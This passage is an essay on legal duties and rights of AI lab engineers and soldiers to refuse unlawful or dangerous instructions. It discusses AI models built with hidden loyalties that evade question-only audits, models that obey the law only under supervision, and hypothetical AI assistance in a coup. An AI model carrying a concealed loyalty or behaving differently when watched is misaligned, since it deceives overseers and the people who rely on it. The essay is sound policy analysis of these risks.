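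No statute mentions hidden loyalties, so a prosecutor would most likely charge the engineer with fraud. Defrauding the government over a contract worth $1 million or more carries up to ten years in prison. Another federal law forbids making defective defence material, but only if the maker intends to harm national defence, and an engineer who just wanted to keep her job could deny that intent. No court has decided such a case, so she can't be certain that a judge would protect her refusal. She has more protection if she reports the plan, since she needs only a reasonable belief that it is illegal.

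The Pentagon would probably want to hear from an employee who discovered that a model was secretly loyal to an AI company. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that the executive branch has every incentive to catch such a model, but no incentive to look for one that favours the executive branch itself. If the model were secretly loyal to the President, the employee would do better to go to Congress.

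If a general ordered an Army programmer to build in the same loyalty to the general, the programmer could refuse without committing an offence, because the order would serve a private end. He might also have a duty to report. Article 94 of the military code requires a service member who knows of a mutiny or sedition taking place to use all reasonable means to inform a superior. Failing to do so carries a maximum penalty of death. Unused hidden code would probably not amount to either crime. If the general used it to start an armed revolt, the programmer could be guilty for staying silent, while the engineer in the same position generally would not be.

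The soldier is in a much worse position than the engineer when told to withhold a test result. If a commander orders an analyst to leave a lawful but embarrassing result out of a press briefing, the analyst has to obey or risk up to five years' confinement, while the engineer risks only her job. But a federal law protects the analyst if he tells a member of Congress or an inspector general about a substantial and specific danger to the public. The engineer has comparable protection only if SB 53 covers her and the danger is catastrophic, or if her lab is a federal contractor. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that whistleblowing may suit AI because trade secrecy can block other ways of finding out about it. For example, nobody outside the lab would know to ask for an unpublished test result.

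### What would a statutory duty add?

A statutory duty to refuse would make it an offence for lab staff to carry out certain instructions. The statute would have to specify which instructions and which staff it covers, what a person must know to be guilty, and whether resigning quietly is enough to satisfy the duty. Prosecutors could enforce it, or a regulator could fine individuals.

The argument for a duty is that it would restrain the person giving the instructions. O'Keefe et al. quote the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who calls the threat of prosecuting subordinates "a very powerful check on executive branch officials". Goldsmith was writing about government, but a chief executive also needs people willing to risk prosecution. An engineer who says she could go to prison is harder to argue with than one who says she is uncomfortable. A duty would also bind the next employee the executive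 asked, whereas a right to refuse lets a more willing colleague do the work.

Another argument for a legal duty to refuse is that it would remove the excuse of obedience, though American civilians already lack this excuse. The duty might still give employees more reason to ask what their work is for, by making them aware that following instructions is no defence.

The main weakness of a duty to refuse is that it means little unless the law clearly defines what is forbidden. A statute requiring staff to refuse "unlawful instructions" would mostly repeat the criminal law. If it required them to refuse "dangerous" instructions, they would have to guess what a court would later think about questions on which safety researchers disagree, and they could go to prison for guessing wrong.

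A duty could also lead to the prosecution of junior employees instead of the executives who instructed them. An engineer's name is on the code, while the chief executive may have given the instruction in conversation, so prosecutors might pursue the engineer because the case is easier. Junior employees are also less able to pay for a good defence. A duty to refuse would not necessarily protect the employees who follow it, either. The Illinois judges who refused to let Roger Balla sue treated his professional duty as a reason he didn't need protection.

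Military lawyers have long worried that soldiers would refuse too many orders. *Why the “Orders Project” is troubling* (2020), an essay criticising the service that connects troops with outside lawyers, quotes a standard treatise on military law. According to the treatise, subordinates who decided for themselves whether orders were lawful would "subvert military discipline". An AI lab can tolerate far more hesitation than an army in combat. But some safety research involves deliberately building a dangerous model to test whether anyone can detect the danger, and researchers threatened with prosecution might refuse to do it.

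A legislature could avoid much of this by punishing the person who gives the instruction, as Maurer proposes for the military, and leaving subordinates to the ordinary law on accomplices. American food and drug law goes further. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the violation and had failed to do so. A similar rule for AI labs would give executives a strong reason to find out what their staff were building, but it would still need a list of forbidden acts.

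### Making hidden loyalties a crime

Building a hidden loyalty is the best candidate for that list. A criminal statute could start from the definition in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which covers only loyalties that someone intentionally created and did not disclose. The statute would also have to settle several other points.

Intent matters because a model can become loyal to someone by accident. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives the example of a badly designed training reward that leaves a model loyal to the company's chief executive. An engineer who made that mistake should not go to prison for it. Someone who discovered the loyalty and sold the model anyway is much more blameworthy, so the statute should probably cover knowingly supplying such a model as well as deliberately making one.

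The statute would also have to define what counts as disclosure and to whom it must be made. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al.) distinguishes secret loyalties from open ones, such as directives in a company's published rules for its models, which customers and the public can at least criticise. It also mentions a frontier model, already in public use, that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A prosecution over that behaviour would fail without evidence that somebody intended it and concealed it.

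Researchers need an exemption, because one of Forethought's proposed research directions is to build models with secret loyalties in order to study them. The offence could therefore require intent to deploy the model without telling the people who rely on it. That would cover the engineer in the example as soon as she started work, since she knows about the sale to the armed forces, but not a colleague who builds the same thing as an experiment.

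Enforcement would be the hardest part. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an experiment in which auditors who could examine a model's weights and training data found its hidden goal, but a team that could only ask the model questions did not. Kwon and colleagues report that secret loyalties that evade question-only audits are already possible. Investigators would therefore depend heavily on tips from staff. Federal prosecutors also answer to the President, who might be the beneficiary. The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, possibly within its own Government Accountability Office. A state crime would let state prosecutors act as well.

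A criminal prohibition would help the engineer even if it were rarely enforced, because it would trigger protections that already exist. In California, she could point to the specific law that the state requires, which Nejadian could not do when he refused to approve the septic systems. In Texas, her refusal would count as a refusal to commit a crime. The trade-secret immunity would cover a confidential report to an official, whether or not the lab had sold the model. A specific prohibition would therefore be more useful to her than a general duty to refuse whatever is unlawful.

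### A right to refuse dangerous work

A specific crime would not cover dangers that nobody has thought to prohibit. Congress could address those by giving lab staff a right to refuse, without penalizing those who comply. Federal law already gives truck drivers such a right. A driver may refuse to operate a vehicle if she reasonably fears that its condition will seriously injure her or the public and her employer has not fixed the problem after she asked. The Labor Department handles complaints.

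An equivalent rule for AI would have to define what counts as a danger, how strong the evidence must be and when the refusal must end. It could borrow the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the proposed federal bill, and require an employee to explain her objection and accept other work in the meantime. It should mention national security as well as public safety, or it might not cover a plot to seize power without violence.

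A right like this would protect the engineer if she refused to help release a model after a frightening test result. The lab could still withhold the result and have a colleague finish the job, so the right would need to come with protection for reporting. A right is better than a duty mainly because mistakes would do much less harm. If she refused because she misjudged the danger in good faith, the lab would lose some of her time, whereas under a duty she could go to prison for wrongly deciding that the work was safe.

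Some employees may already be able to object on grounds of conscience. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to reasonably accommodate sincere religious beliefs, and can also cover comparable nonreligious ones. *The right to not use AI at work* (Nugent, 2026) describes two workers who won exemptions from using AI in their jobs: a Humanist who thought he had to take personal responsibility for the morality of his actions, and a Unitarian Universalist software engineer. Both employers agreed to the exemptions, so neither case set a precedent. An engineer with such beliefs might use this law to move to other work, much as Major Pfaff should have been able to. But it would not help a colleague whose objection was purely technical, even if the colleague had better evidence.

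### Orders that are lawful but "manifestly unethical"

A right to refuse dangerous work already covers work that is legal. Military lawyers have argued for years about whether officers should go further and refuse lawful orders that are morally wrong. The Star Tribune's *The military may find itself in an impossible situation* gives the example of a president who sends troops to do police work that is unnecessary, reckless or politically partisan. The order would almost certainly be legal, but it would be unethical under the officers' professional code.

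For *The Military Officer’s Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders*, Braver (2026) spent six months observing a military college and interviewed people who write Army doctrine. Braver found an influential view that officers swear loyalty to the Constitution and its ideals, and should therefore reject any order that is illegal, unethical or immoral. According to Rational Standard's *The Duty to Disobey Unlawful Orders*, a group of former military lawyers also thinks there may be a professional duty to disobey an immoral order even if it is lawful.

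Braver thinks this view leans too far towards refusal, and that officers should disobey only orders that are "illegal or manifestly unethical". An officer who refuses should tell superiors at once and risk punishment. The word "manifestly" works much as it does in the law on superior orders, leaving doubtful cases to the commander. The risk of punishment should also discourage officers from refusing over ordinary policy disagreements.

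Maurer (2025), in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, considers a narrower group, senior commanders who receive an apparently lawful order to use force at home in ways that threaten civil liberties. Maurer wants Congress to enact a limited safe harbour to guide these commanders and protect some acts of defiance. This would remove in advance some of the consequences that Braver would let an officer face.

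Both articles are about the armed forces, but their standards can also be applied to the engineer. It is manifestly unethical to hide from the army that the model it relies on is loyal to the chief executive, whether or not a court would find fraud. The withheld test result is a less clear case. If it shows that a model on public sale gives expert help with nerve agents, hardly anyone would defend withholding it. If it shows only that the model's reasoning has become somewhat harder to follow, competent researchers could disagree about whether it matters, so the standard would not support a refusal.

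Maurer's approach is the better model for an AI lab. The main reason for punishing a disobedient officer is that elected civilians must control the army. A lab's chief executive is not elected, and staff who sometimes refuse lawful work do not threaten democracy. The "manifestly unethical" standard could reasonably be used to decide which employees are protected for refusing, but it would be a poor basis for prosecuting those who comply. The Constitution requires a criminal law to give fair notice of what it forbids, and this standard would have difficulty meeting that requirement.

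### Licences and promises

The officers Braver describes share a professional code, and their judgment carries weight only within their own field of competence. AI engineers have no binding code, but a licensing system could create one. The legislature would have to define which work needs a licence, and a board would write the code and could revoke the licence of anyone who broke it. Civil engineers offer a precedent, since the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to put public safety first and, if someone overrules their judgment in a way that endangers life or property, to notify their employer and any other appropriate authority.

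Licensing has gone badly in software. The American body that sets engineering exams introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Most states also exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, and that exemption would cover nearly everyone at an AI lab. Licensing every researcher would be slow and would keep out talented people for little benefit. A more practical version would require one licensed person to sign the safety case for each frontier model, as an engineer signs the plans for a bridge. That person could refuse to sign, and the lab could not hand the task to an unlicensed colleague.

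Labs could also promise a right to refuse in their employment contracts, without waiting for legislation. The contract would have to specify which instructions an employee may decline, who decides disputes and what she receives if the company breaches it. She would enforce it herself, in court or before an arbitrator. OpenAI's reporting policy already forbids retaliation against staff who refuse to take part in misconduct, but management can rewrite a policy, so it protects staff less than a contract term would.

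Contracts can be slow to change even when a company accepts criticism of them, as Google's case shows. In November 2026 The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported that Google DeepMind staff were petitioning against a non-disparagement clause that still applied after they left. Google said it did not plan to enforce the clause against former staff and had begun removing it from new contracts, but it had not changed the old ones. One employee said that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

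Contract terms are the quickest of these reforms and the easiest to tailor to a particular lab. They are weakest against the chief executive in the example, because the person giving the instruction also controls the company's promises. An engineer would be safer if an independent board member or an outside arbitrator decided whether her refusal was justified.

### Should the duty apply to AI systems too?

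All these reforms assume that a chief executive needs human help, but Davidson and colleagues warn that this may not remain true. O'Keefe et al. want the law to place duties on AI agents themselves, and to require people to design agents that refuse to act illegally even when their users demand it. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) cites work on "rebel agents" that predates this proposal. Such agents may reject a goal that conflicts with their own motivations, whereas O'Keefe et al. would base refusal on public law.

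They illustrate the need with the example of a prison. If a human warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, the prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner cannot sue the system because it is not a person. The medical staff acted on a false instruction, and the state may be immune. The prisoner may therefore have no remedy, which makes it much more important that the system does not break the law in the first place.

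O'Keefe et al. prefer legal limits to ethical ones chosen by the developer, because elected representatives make the law and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. AI companies, by contrast, employ a small, unrepresentative group of people. They cite the anger in 2024 when Google's Gemini, apparently tuned to show more diverse people, produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. O'Keefe et al. do not want a fixed list of rules in the software, because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts.

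A law-following model would refuse to break into the election officials' accounts, so the chief executive would first need somebody to disable the refusal. The model would help withhold the test result, since no law forbids that. It would refuse to help build the hidden loyalty only if it classified the work as fraud. Legal uncertainty would cause much the same trouble for the model as for the engineer.

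O'Keefe et al. sketch several sample statutes, including one that would require anyone developing an AI agent to take reasonable care that it follows the law. They also suggest that anyone who wants to use agents in government should first have to prove that the agents follow the law. Rules like these could also help human staff, although the article does not make this argument. If the law required a lab to build agents that refuse to break the law, an engineer told to leave that refusal out could point to a specific legal violation, and she would be much better protected if she refused or reported the instruction.

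O'Keefe et al. acknowledge that current training methods cannot guarantee that an AI agent will follow the law. They are also unsure which laws an agent should follow, and whether it should sometimes take an action that might be illegal. Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that a model might only appear lawful, obeying the law in tests and breaking it when supervision weakens. A model with a hidden loyalty would be especially likely to pass such tests, because its maker would have designed it to.

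An agent that follows the law still needs to know whose interpretation to accept. In *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, Davidson (2026) imagines a general who orders an AI system to send an automated corps to seize the Capitol. The general shows it a genuine memo from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel saying that the deployment is lawful, but the head of the office is his associate. The system may assist a coup if it accepts the memo, but rejecting it would put the system's own reading of the law above that of an authoritative legal body. Human drone operators faced a similar problem when government lawyers approved the boat strikes, but thousands of copies of one model would probably all decide the same way.

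Davidson also describes a lawful order to connect every automated unit in the American military to a single terminal, which would let anyone holding the terminal, including a thief, command the entire force. An officer who applied Braver's standard might refuse, but a system that refused only illegal orders would comply. O'Keefe et al. allow for other safeguards in such cases, since they do not claim that the law should be the only limit on what an AI agent will do for its user.
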